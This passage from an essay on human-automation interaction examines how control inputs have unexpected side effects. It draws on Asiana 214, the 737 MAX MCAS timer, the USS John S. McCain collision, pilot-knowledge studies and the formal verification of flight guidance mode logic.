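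One ground instructor had encountered the behaviour three times himself and told his students about it, including the pilot of flight 214. He called it an anomaly. NTSB member Robert Sumwalt objected to that word in a separate statement, since the system was doing what Boeing had designed it to do. The word may have mattered, because students who hear about an anomaly learn that something once went wrong, not that the system will do the same thing next time.

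Certification authorities had also come across the problem. Sumwalt describes an FAA test pilot who was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787's autothrottle failed to maintain speed in flight level change and hold. He had 500 hours on the 777, which had essentially the same logic. He raised his concern within the FAA, and officials at EASA, the European regulator, became concerned too. Boeing then put clearer guidance in the 787 manuals.

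Sumwalt says nothing was done for the 777, which is hard to reconcile with the simulator instructor's account of a 2012 update to the 777 manual. Either way, the pilot of flight 214 had not absorbed the rule. Asiana's chief 777 pilot told investigators that the rule was in the manual but not in the airline's training curriculum.

This evidence comes from interviews and from Sumwalt's own inquiries, so it doesn't establish what proportion of 777 pilots had the rule wrong. A head of training at a large airline told Sumwalt that pilots did not understand it well. However, AIN reports Cox's explanation that all Boeing widebodies had used the same logic since the 767 in the early 1980s. The 777 had been flying since 1995 without a fatal crash. Many pilots evidently flew safely with the coupling, whether or not they understood it, because a normal approach gives them other ways to catch a falling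 airspeed.

On flight 214, Cox counts 28 seconds between the airspeed falling below 137 knots and the instructor advancing the thrust levers, on a sunny day with the runway in view. He finds it hard to understand why none of the three pilots acted sooner. Their reliance on the autothrottle explains why the engines were still at idle, but only part of the delay. The instructor saw 120 knots at about 200 feet and thought the autothrottle might not be working, but he did not move the levers for about ten more seconds.

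### MCAS and the five-second timer

Unlike the 777, where the pilot's override lasted too long, the Boeing 737 MAX had a function that came back after pilots overrode it. This function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. When MCAS activated, it trimmed the nose down.

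Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS activated on false data, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. Indonesia's transport safety investigator, KNKT, examined the first crash. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes the original software step by step:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) exceeded a threshold.
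2. It moved the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound).
3. In the manoeuvre it was meant for, the angle of attack would then fall. MCAS would return the stabilizer to its original position and reset.
4. At any point, a pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control yoke. This also reset MCAS after a delay of five seconds.
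5. If the high angle of attack persisted for more than five seconds after that reset, MCAS issued another nose-down command.

The pilot's trim input brought the nose back up, but as a side effect it also made MCAS ready to act again. With a sensor that kept giving high angle-of-attack readings, the reset in step 3 would never happen, so on this description the pilot's own correction prepared the next activation. The pilot still had to make the correction, because otherwise the aircraft would have stayed trimmed nose-down.

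KNKT explains that the reset rested on an assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. If they did, each new activation would start from a balanced aircraft. If they did not, the remainder could build up. Suppose, to simplify, that MCAS moves the stabilizer by the same amount m each time and the pilot takes back p. After n rounds, the stabilizer is out of position by

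n(m − p).

If the pilot reverses each movement completely, p = m and the total stays at zero. If the pilot reverses only 80 per cent each time, the total is 0.2m after one round, which may be easy enough to hold with the column, but it reaches m after five. In the real system, the size of each movement varied with the angle of attack and Mach number that the software received at the time.

MCAS therefore contained a process model too, at least implicitly. Five seconds after a pilot's trim input, the software started afresh, whatever position the pilot had left the stabilizer in. The pilot could assume that the problem was over once the stabilizer stopped moving. When a partial correction left the aircraft out of trim, the pilot's assumption about MCAS and the software's implicit assumption about the pilot were both wrong.

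MCAS also removed an effect that 737 pilots could expect from the control column. On all 737 models, moving the column interrupts stabilizer commands in the opposite direction, so pulling back normally stops an automatic nose-down movement. MCAS had to be able to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing changed the first officer's switching module to disable that interruption while MCAS was active. Pulling back then still moved the elevator but no longer stopped the stabilizer. The missing interruption belongs to K(s,a) ∖ E(s,a), the effects that the operator expects but does not get.

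The timer was one of several problems with MCAS, and two others can obscure its role. One was the sensor fault that activated MCAS. Each flight control computer took its angle of attack from the sensor on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, so a single bad sensor could activate it. On the Lion Air aircraft, a sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). If the sensor had been correct, MCAS would have stayed inactive and the timer would not have mattered.

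Boeing had also not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, so the Lion Air pilots could not have known its reset rule. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before the crash, and that crew did not understand what was happening either. They landed safely with the help of a third pilot who was riding in the cockpit.

A function's reset can still be dangerous after pilots have been told about the function. The FAA issued an emergency directive about the aircraft after the Lion Air crash, and KNKT reprints it. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how false data from the left sensor then triggered four successive activations on the Ethiopian flight. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the crew eventually could not overcome the nose-down trim with either the columns or the electric trim switches.

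KNKT treated the repeated activations as a problem in their own right. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's finding that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond, coupled with the repeated activations, were incorrect. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The NTSB was also concerned that the pilots' responses in the accidents did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard assessments.

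### An override that left the autopilot on

A Saab 2000 registered G-LGNO came close to disaster because an override suspended too little, so the 777 case does not show that an override should suspend as little as possible. According to the *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document*, the pilots were pulling the nose up and believed that the autopilot had disengaged. It was still on, and it used the pitch trim to push the nose back down to regain the selected altitude. The aircraft descended to 1,100 feet above the sea before it began to climb.

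Here the pilots expected the autopilot to disconnect as a side effect of their override, but it stayed on. The investigators recommended that the European regulator require changes so that the autopilot would not create a hazard when a crew applied an override force. Keeping the autopilot on endangered the Saab, but keeping the low-speed protection on would probably have helped Asiana 214, so a designer cannot apply a single rule, such as "keep everything else running", to every override.

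### USS John S. McCain

Operators also take over functions from each other. On a ship's bridge, one watchkeeper may pass the steering or the engine controls to another, and the software has to transfer only those controls.

The destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. The destroyer's crew operated the steering and throttles from touchscreens, which could pass control from one station on the bridge to another. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, an order from the captain began the sequence that led to the collision. At 5:19 a.m. he noticed that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the engines at the same time. He ordered the crew to give the throttles to a second watchkeeper, the lee helmsman, and leave the steering with the helmsman.

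While trying to transfer the throttles to the lee helmsman's station, the watchkeepers accidentally transferred the steering too. They also "un-ganged" the throttles, so the port (left) and starboard (right) throttles no longer moved together.

| Control | Actual state after the transfer | What the crew took it to be |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Working, at the lee helmsman's station | Lost |
| Throttles | Separate, so that moving one left the other unchanged | No mismatch recognised |

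The helmsman had been using one to four degrees of right rudder to hold the ship on course against the current, and without it the ship would tend to drift left. When he found that he could not steer, he concluded that the steering had failed. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB's announcement of its findings, reports that steering had been available throughout. The difference mattered for what the crew did next, because a failure requires someone to bring a backup into use, while steering that has moved to another station only requires someone there to turn the wheel or pass control back.

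The lee helmsman then slowed only the port throttle. With more thrust on the starboard side, the ship turned left faster, towards the tanker. According to the NTSB's conclusions, reprinted by PassageMaker, the rest of the bridge team did not notice the mismatch because nobody was monitoring how he carried out his orders. When the crew tried to regain control of the rudder, they briefly turned it to port by mistake from the backup steering position in the stern, which delayed the turn away. The ships collided at 5:24, about five minutes after the captain's order, and ten sailors died.

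The accidental transfer was a side effect if one touch on the screen transferred both the throttles and the steering. If a watchkeeper touched the steering control by mistake, the transfer was the unwanted primary effect of a slip, much like turning the wrong knob at Bangalore. The Navy's short account calls the transfer accidental, which fits either case. Either would have left the helmsman with the same wrong process model, but they call for different remedies.

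An earlier choice, to steer in a mode called backup manual, had a clearer side effect. According to the NTSB, this mode removed a safeguard against inadvertent transfers of control between stations, and the NTSB's probable-cause statement calls the resulting transfer "unilateral". Selecting backup manual therefore changed the rules for transferring control as well as how the crew steered the ship. A watchkeeper who had learned the touchscreens in another mode could reasonably expect the safeguard to be there.

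The NTSB mainly blamed a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, rather than the interface. The lack of oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The NTSB listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. According to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, Singapore's investigators found that the collision happened because the warship turned suddenly to port after a transfer of controls had confused its crew. They also criticised the tanker's crew for not doing enough to avoid the collision.

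### The accelerator in a car with driver assistance

Drivers face a similar division of control. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, combines cruise control that adjusts speed to traffic with a separate steering function. If the driver presses the accelerator, the cruise control stops braking for what is ahead, but the steering function carries on. Both parts of this rule are defensible, because a driver who presses the pedal to get past a hazard needs the car to respond, and if the steering assistance dropped out at the same moment, the driver would have to take over the steering as well.

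In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and had his foot on the accelerator while he looked for it.

In the resulting case, Benavides v. Tesla, the company argued that McGee alone was responsible because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road, and had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned one third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered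 Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

We can't tell from the verdict how much the pedal's effect mattered, because the plaintiffs' case also covered Tesla's marketing and the roads on which Autopilot would work. We also can't tell why McGee expected the car to protect him. He may not have had the rule about the accelerator in mind, or he may have known it but not realised, while reaching for the phone, that he was pressing the pedal hard enough for it to apply. In either case the car kept steering, which could easily lead a driver to think the rest of the system was still working.

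## Why operators do not know of the effect and do not notice it

As the Key Largo crash suggests, operators can miss a side effect because they don't know the rule behind it or because they don't notice the change. Operators who don't know the rule can't predict the change. They could still learn of it from a display, but only if they look at the right one and understand it, and people who expect no change have little reason to look.

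### What manuals and training leave out

A pilot who wanted to learn every effect of every input from the manual would have many rules to remember. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) wanted to explain why skilled pilots misunderstood the Boeing 737's autopilot, so he first had to write down the rules for when each mode starts and stops. He found 44 rules for just four of the vertical modes, and estimated that a pilot would have to remember one or two hundred for the whole autopilot.

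Javaux could not produce this list from the operations manual alone, because the manual was incomplete in places and wrong in others. It also scattered the facts about each mode. For example, the autopilot sometimes drops vertical speed mode by itself, but the manual gave the conditions for this under speed protection, not under vertical speed. Javaux also needed the maintenance training manual, simulator sessions, and interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and few pilots have time for this much research.

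Rodriguez and colleagues found similar gaps between the pilot's guide and the specification of their partly invented flight management system. Besides the conflicting conditions for starting an early descent, they found ambiguity about where cruise ends and early descent begins. The specification also contained modes that no display announced, including one for the type of vertical guidance. A pilot starting an early descent has to make sure that the programmed profile is engaged. The display shows whether it is, but in the model that the researchers built from the guide, only the pilot's own command could affect this. A pilot who relied on the guide could therefore be surprised when the profile disengaged for another reason.

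Training fills only some of the gaps in operators' knowledge. Around 1990, Nadine Sarter and David Woods watched ten airline crews retrain for the Boeing 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon learned set procedures for standard tasks. Most of their errors and questions in later sessions concerned how the parts of the system affected one another. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle did during a normal take-off but be unable to work out what that meant for an aborted take-off.

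In *What's it doing now?* (2000), Randy Mumaw, a human-factors specialist at Boeing, wrote that conversion courses covered the basics and left pilots to learn more on the job, where they had no teacher and too little feedback about the system's state. The automation could also seem inconsistent because its rules were so complex. Pilots ended up with a limited set of procedures and no underlying model for working out what the system would do in a new situation. The Asiana evidence suggests that this problem outlasted the 1990s, since the rule about hold mode was in the 777 manual but not in the airline's training curriculum.

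### How everyday use simplifies the rules

Practice can teach operators rules that are too simple. Javaux's account of how this happens starts from the finite-state system, which is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Buchner and Funke (1993), in *Finite-state Automata*, had already proposed using such systems to study how people learn to control changing environments. With such a system, an experimenter can specify exactly what there is to learn and compare it with what a person has learned. In the notation used earlier, this means comparing E(s,a), the changes an input makes, with K(s,a), the changes the operator expects.

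Javaux calls his first mechanism frequential simplification. If one of a rule's two conditions is almost always true when the operator uses the rule, the operator never has to think about that condition and eventually forgets it. For example, pressing the 737's altitude hold switch makes the aircraft level off, unless the autopilot is following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Pilots use the switch on most flights but rarely while on the glideslope, so they remember only that pressing it levels the aircraft. Pilots who need to level off during an approach may press the switch repeatedly, with no result.

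| What the 737 does | Full conditions | What some pilots remember |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the present altitude | The pilot presses the switch, and the autopilot is not following the glideslope | The pilot presses the switch |
| Levels off after a go-around flown with two autopilots | The aircraft nears the selected altitude, that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above it when the go-around began, and the tail trim suits a single autopilot | The aircraft nears the selected altitude |
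| Leaves vertical speed mode to protect the airspeed | The airspeed is more than 5 knots below the selected speed and is not rising | Nothing, because they do not know the rule |

The last row results from a different kind of rarity. The whole rule rarely applies, so the pilot remembers it weakly or not at all. The second row combines both kinds of rarity, because go-arounds are rare and the extra conditions are usually met when one happens. A pilot who relies on the simplified rule may not check that the aircraft is levelling off, and it could climb through the selected altitude.

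The same reasoning applies to side effects that occur only in certain states. Suppose the system is in such a state on a fraction r of the occasions when an operator gives the input. If the occasions are independent, the chance that the side effect never occurs in n uses is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 2 per cent, about 13 per cent of operators will not have encountered the side effect after 100 uses. Each of them will have seen 100 examples that fit the wrong rule and none that contradict it.

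Javaux's second mechanism, inferential simplification, comes from how people look for patterns. Pulling hard enough on the control column takes the 737's autopilot out of any of the four vertical modes he studied, so a pilot can remember one general rule instead of four. This saves effort and works well as long as the rule holds in every mode. But pilots also learn that the autopilot levels the aircraft at the selected altitude in several climbing and descending modes, and they extend this to go-around mode, which has the extra conditions in the table. Because they rarely use this mode, they have gaps in their knowledge of it, which they fill with the general rule.

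One of the 44 rules closely resembles the suspected trigger at Bangalore. If a pilot changes the selected altitude by more than 100 feet while the 737 is capturing the old one, the autopilot switches to vertical speed mode. At other times, turning the altitude knob doesn't cause this change. Javaux doesn't report how many pilots know the rule, but by his account it would be easy to forget, because altitude capture takes up only a short part of a climb or descent. The 737 also shows that an autopilot can be designed to respond to this input without starting an idle descent like the A320's.

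Javaux first tried to predict pilots' difficulties from the logical complexity of each rule. The altitude rule just described has three conditions: the autopilot is in altitude capture, the pilot changes the selected altitude, and the change is more than 100 feet. Someone who checks them in turn and stops at the first false one needs, on average,

1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 checks,

if each condition is equally likely to be true or false. Javaux concluded that this measure could not explain which errors pilots made. It treats every rule in isolation and ignores both how often pilots use it and how much it resembles other rules. A rule can be simple to apply and still be hard to learn from experience.

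He called his results preliminary. He had obtained the frequencies by interviewing instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena, some of whom rarely flew in normal service. The mechanisms explained most of the difficulties that researchers and instructors already knew about, but this is a weak test because he could choose mechanisms that fit. He also predicted several gaps that nobody had reported, and instructors at the airline confirmed them, which is better evidence. He still needed to test the pilots themselves.

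Javaux (2002), in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, bases this account on implicit learning, which happens without the learner's awareness. On one influential view, people facing many variables and no obvious structure learn the underlying rules unconsciously. Perruchet, Gallego and Savy, in *A critical reappraisal of the evidence for unconscious abstraction of deterministic rules*, question the evidence for this. Their criticism does not affect frequential simplification, because a pilot who has never seen the altitude hold switch fail has no evidence of the missing condition, whether the learning is conscious or not. It matters more for inferential simplification, which requires pilots to form general rules, although they could also do this deliberately.

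### What pilots knew when researchers asked them

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods tested the knowledge of twenty airline pilots, who each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around situations that pilots had described as difficult in an earlier survey, and asked many of their questions during quiet parts of the flight so that the pilots would answer in context.

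Fewer than six of the pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse when they had to explain or predict what the system would do.

| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a take-off at 40 knots? | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Which two mode messages should appear during take-off? | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
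| At what height does go-around mode become available during a landing? | 5 knew |
| How do you leave approach mode once the aircraft is following both radio beams? | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

The take-off question is the closest to a side effect. Javaux explains that above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disengages the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle stays engaged and moves the levers forward again if the pilot lets go. Pilots usually practised abandoning take-offs at high speed, the more dangerous case, where they could rely on the disengagement without thinking about it. At low speed they would expect an effect that does not occur, so their error belongs to K(s,a) ∖ E(s,a).

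Experience closed some of the gaps. None of the six pilots in training could say what would happen if they demanded too steep a climb in vertical speed mode (the autopilot changes mode to protect the airspeed), but nine of the 14 experienced pilots could. However, the two groups differed substantially on only three tasks. With only 20 volunteers, the percentages are rough and cannot be used to estimate how often pilots in general would make these errors.

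Some of the pilots had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. Of the 16 who left out the autothrottle, three realised their omission when the researchers asked about it directly. *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments* offers an explanation for such errors. In its model, a person fails to retrieve a relevant fact from memory and then acts on a default assumption without noticing the lapse. Such a person can pass a written test on the fact and still fail to apply it.

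### Where pilots look after giving an input

A pilot who checks for the intended result of an input checks only the expected changes, K(s,a), which by definition exclude unmodelled side effects. The pilot is then likely to omit the repair, such as re-entering the altitude limits after a runway change, because no failed command or unfinished step prompts it.

Deletions are particularly hard to notice because they leave nothing to look at. In their experiment, Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and steering bars disappeared from the main attitude display, which pilots look at constantly during an approach, yet some took several minutes to realise that something was wrong. A deleted altitude limit is even easier to miss, since it may be on a page that nobody has open.

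Pilots must also look in a different place from where they acted to see the result. Hutchins's *The integrated mode management interface* reports that on the main airliners of the time, pilots selected modes with switches on a control panel, but the automation's actual state appeared on separate displays called flight mode annunciators. A pilot who looked only at the panel saw the modes they had selected, which were not necessarily the active ones.

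The annunciator can be difficult to read too. Javaux gives several examples from the 737:

- When a pilot selects altitude hold, the autopilot also engages a thrust mode that holds the airspeed. This side effect appears in a different column from the mode the pilot selected.
- When a pilot selects level change mode, its name never appears on the annunciator. The pilot has to infer it from a combination of thrust and speed messages.
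- When the aircraft levels off temporarily during a programmed climb or descent, the annunciator shows altitude hold, although the vertical navigation mode is still engaged. The only clue to this is in the thrust column.

In the last example, a pilot could look at exactly the right display, read it correctly and come away with the wrong mode.

In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots monitored basic flight data much more than the displays of the automation's settings. They often failed to notice automatic mode changes, and often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

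Pilots' failure to verify selected modes complicates the idea that they catch errors of commission by checking for the effect they intended. If they often skip the display that would confirm even their intended mode, they must be checking in some other way or not at all. They may watch the aircraft instead, which would fit Woods and Sarter's earlier observation that crews tended to discover a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays. A pilot who selects a descent and sees the altitude falling has some confirmation of the primary effect, but this is weak evidence about the mode, because several modes produce a descent and they may look alike for some time.

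Mumaw's slides, written before the analysis was complete, describe what appears to be the same experiment. In the scenario, a runway change had several side effects. It deleted the take-off speeds, left a gap in the programmed route, and changed a restriction at one point from "9000" to "9000A". The first means crossing the point at 9,000 feet and the second means crossing it at or above 9,000 feet, so the added letter would allow the aircraft to be much higher than the pilot had intended. The researchers also artificially changed the mode display three times to see whether the pilots noticed. The published findings emphasise modes, so they are more relevant to side effects that change a mode than to those that change stored data.

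Eye movements are imperfect evidence of what somebody knows. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know something without having looked at its indication. For example, a pilot might learn of a mode change from a colleague. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as control inputs or the pilot's own report. The 747 study combined eye tracking with records of the pilots' behaviour and tests of their knowledge, and found that gaps in their understanding and poorly visible system states both contributed to the failures.

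*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) compares a computer model of visual attention with pooled results on pilots who failed to notice unexpected, safety-critical events. It describes such failures as examples of change blindness, in which people miss a visible change, particularly if it is inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. This can happen even to a pilot who knows the automation perfectly, but a knowledge gap makes it more likely because, as Mumaw argues, pilots' knowledge of the system guides their monitoring. For example, a pilot who knows that a runway change clears the altitude limits has a reason to open the page that lists them.

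The two gaps also maintain each other. Suppose an operator notices the side effect on only a fraction d of the occasions when it occurs. The chance of never having noticed it in n uses is then

(1 − rd)ⁿ.

With r at 2 per cent, as before, and d at 25 per cent, about 61 per cent of operators will not have noticed the side effect after 100 uses, although only 13 per cent will not have encountered it. Those who have not noticed it will continue to expect no change, which keeps d low. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why years of experience may not correct a wrong rule.

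A second pilot may not catch what the first one misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded the eye movements of Boeing 737 crews to study how pilots monitor together. His results suggest that what accident reports call inadequate monitoring may be parallel monitoring, in which both pilots attend to the same things and so leave the same things unwatched. If both also learned the same incomplete rule, neither has a reason to check for the side effect.

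### How common mode problems are

Surveys suggest that many pilots have trouble with automation, but the questions were about surprises or mode errors in general, not side effects. In Earl Wiener's surveys of Boeing 757 pilots in the late 1980s, about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods put similar questions to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45 per cent agreed that there were still modes and features of the flight management system that they did not understand, but pilots who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply.

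The more experienced 737 pilots were more confident. Among those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67 per cent disagreed that there were modes they did not understand, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer hours. Some of this difference surely reflects real learning. But in a survey like this, pilots can report only the gaps they know about, so a pilot whose mental model omits a side effect would have no reason to report a gap. Sarter and Woods warned that people can overestimate how well they understand a system, especially one that gives little feedback.

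The pilots' descriptions are more informative than the percentages. They included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and nine of data that failed to carry over from one page of the computer to another. In a typical case of the second problem, a pilot reduced the cruising speed and expected the descent speed to change too, as a side effect. It did not, and the pilot was surprised when the aircraft accelerated as it began to descend.

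A later Australian survey of 1,268 pilots found that 73 per cent had at some time selected a wrong mode by mistake, and that the automation still surprised 61 per cent at times. The first figure covers whole careers, so it could be high even if each pilot made the error only once. It also includes slips, such as pressing the wrong button, which need not involve a wrong process model.

Researchers at MIT counted 184 incidents involving problems with mode awareness. The count shows that the problem recurs, but calculating a rate would also require the number of flights and an estimate of unreported incidents. Pilots are also less likely to report a side effect that they never noticed or that caused no trouble. We therefore cannot use any of these figures to determine what share of automation surprises comes from side effects.

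### Whether a wrong process model explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to many explanations of this type. They argue that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" often just relabel what happened. For example, an investigator learns that a crew missed a mode change, concludes that they had lost awareness of the mode, and then gives that loss as the reason they missed the change. The explanation is circular, and no evidence could count against it.

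Woods, Sarter and colleagues, who support the mode-confusion research, share part of this concern. They describe attributing error as a social and psychological process, not an objective technical one. They also warn that people who know how an event ended judge the decisions that led to it differently. A mode message that looks obvious to an investigator was one of many items competing for the crew's attention at the time.

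Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in defence of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argued that researchers can measure these separately from performance and use them to make predictions that can be proved wrong. On this view, situation awareness is no more circular than other psychological concepts if researchers have evidence for it besides the error they want to explain.

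We can apply the same standard to a wrong process model. The objection is strong for Strasbourg, where we have to infer what the crew believed from the descent that followed. It is weaker for San Francisco, because the pilot described the rule he had been using, but he did so after the crash, when he had a motive and an opportunity to reconstruct his reasoning. The answers from instructors who were not on the flight are more independent evidence, and at least one of them gave the same wrong rule.

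Experiments avoid more of the problem. Before anything had gone wrong, Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would abandon a take-off, and they could judge the answers by how the autothrottle worked rather than by how an accident had ended. They still had to decide what counted as a deficiency. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. The researchers doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would think to do this. That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment did not test it, because the pilots were asked only to describe the procedure.

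The dispute also affects where to look for a remedy. Robert de Boer and Dekker surveyed airline pilots about automation surprises and found that their data fitted an explanation based on how people and machines make sense of a situation together better than one based on errors in an individual's thinking. Side effects can be described in either way, because the gap between E(s,a) and K(s,a) depends on both the design and the pilot, and the gap alone doesn't determine which should change. Saying that K is too small puts the fault in the pilot's knowledge, while saying that E is too large or too poorly displayed puts it in the design.

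## Finding side effects in a specification

A designer can start looking for side effects without knowing what any pilot believes. The software's specification determines what each input does in each state, so in principle the designer can use it alone to work out E(s,a), the set of changes that follow input a in state s. But the rules that affect one button may be spread across the whole specification, and even people who know it well miss some of them.

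Joshi and colleagues used software tools to search the specification of a flight guidance system for side effects. A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and altitude with the desired values and works out the pitch and roll commands that will reduce the difference. They tried to prove statements that were probably false, such as that a switch has only one effect, and learned from how the proofs failed. Engineers usually use these tools to confirm statements they believe, such as that the autopilot engages only when a pilot presses its switch.

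### The enumeration procedure

Their procedure works like this:

1. List every input the operator can give and every variable in the system's state.
2. Take one input and one variable, and state what the input should do to the variable. If the input is meant to change this variable, the statement describes the primary effect. Otherwise, it says that the variable stays as it was.
3. Use a tool to try to prove the statement for every state.
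4. If the proof fails, find the exception that made it fail, add it to the statement and return to step 3.
5. When the proof succeeds, record the statement. Any change in it beyond the primary effect is a side effect. Go back to step 2 with the next pair.
6. When no pairs are left, review the results with pilots and human-factors experts.

With m inputs and n variables, there are m × n statements to prove. The analyst first assumes that E(s,a) = P(a), meaning that each input has only its primary effect in every state. Each failed proof points to states where this assumption is wrong. At the end, the analyst has the complete E for the listed variables.

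Joshi and colleagues applied this to the switch for a pilot's flight director. They first claimed that pressing the switch leaves the autopilot unchanged, and the tool proved the claim within seconds.

They then considered the mode display, which names the active modes at the top of each pilot's main screen. They needed a few attempts to describe how the switch affects this display, because that depends on five conditions.

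| Condition when the pilot presses the switch | Effect on the mode display | Where the pilot can see the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The mode display is off | Comes on, whatever the other conditions are | Own screen |
| The mode display is on, and the pilot's own flight director was off | Stays on | Own screen |
| The mode display is on, and the aircraft is flying too fast | Stays on | Visual and audible alarms |
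| The mode display is on, and the autopilot is engaged | Stays on | Own screen |
| The mode display is on, and the other pilot's flight director is on | Stays on | The other pilot's screen only |
| The mode display is on, and none of the four conditions above that keep it on applies | Goes off | The pilot would have to check all of them |

Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations. The mode display comes on in 16 of them, stays on in 15 and goes off in one. Some of the 32 should never occur, because the mode display is meant to be on whenever either flight director is. A pilot who thinks the switch simply turns the mode display on and off will therefore be wrong in many states. The proof covers only the case where the pilot's own side of the system is active and no higher-priority event arrives at the same moment.

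### Finding hidden modes

Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the pilot can see each condition, and the last column of the table comes from that question. A pilot who cannot see a condition cannot predict what the switch will do, even if they know the rule perfectly.

Suppose the mode display and the pilot's own flight director are on, the autopilot is off and the speed is normal. The other pilot's flight director alone then determines whether the mode display goes off, and the pilot can check that flight director only by looking across at the other screen. Joshi and colleagues classify this as a hidden mode if that screen is not easy enough to see.

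They thought this hidden mode was probably not a significant source of confusion, and little is at stake when the only effect is that some text disappears. But the same condition can matter much more. On the A320 at Bangalore and the 777 at San Francisco, turning both flight directors off would have made the engines hold the airspeed again, but in each case one stayed on.

Applying the procedure to a complete specification of the 777's autothrottle would have identified both this reset and the change to hold mode when the pilot pulled the levers back. Boeing's engineers already knew about hold mode, since they had designed it. The results would have helped the crew only if they had led to a design change or been included in the manuals and training courses.

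Small changes to the procedure let the analyst find other troublesome features. The analyst can find commands the system ignores by trying to prove that every input changes something visible. The analyst can find entries the system could interpret in more than one way, like the "33" at Strasbourg, by checking whether the effect of an input depends on the current mode.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for every way the system can enter roll mode, a default that pilots never select directly. For example, the system falls back on it when another lateral mode ends. If the mode display is off, pressing the button for flight level change, a vertical mode, also puts the lateral guidance into roll mode as a side effect.

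They started with 19 known ways into roll mode and checked each one, which often revealed exceptions. For example, the flight level change button does not lead to roll mode if either pilot presses the heading button at the same moment. They then tried to prove that no other way existed. The proof failed, and the attempt turned up two more, for a total of 21. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had not been able to produce the full list without the tools.

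### Theorem provers and model checkers

Joshi and colleagues used two kinds of tool, one of which was a model checker called NuSMV. In its simplest form, a model checker tries every possible input from the system's initial state, then does the same from each new state until none remain. If a state violates the analyst's statement, the tool prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of inputs that led to that state.

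Model checking searches a system's possible states automatically, but their number can double with every yes-or-no variable, so 30 such variables can produce about a billion states. Adding an altitude in feet can multiply the total by tens of thousands. Mode logic suits model checking because it consists mostly of yes-or-no variables and short lists of options. According to Degani and Heymann's *Pilot autopilot interaction* (2000), logical statements make up more than 80 per cent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, and the rest is continuous equations.

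The other tool, PVS, is a theorem prover. It derives the statement from the specification by rules of logic instead of visiting states one by one. In the same way, we can use algebra to show that (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 for every x without trying any numbers. The number of states is therefore no obstacle, but the user has to guide the proof, which takes considerable expertise.

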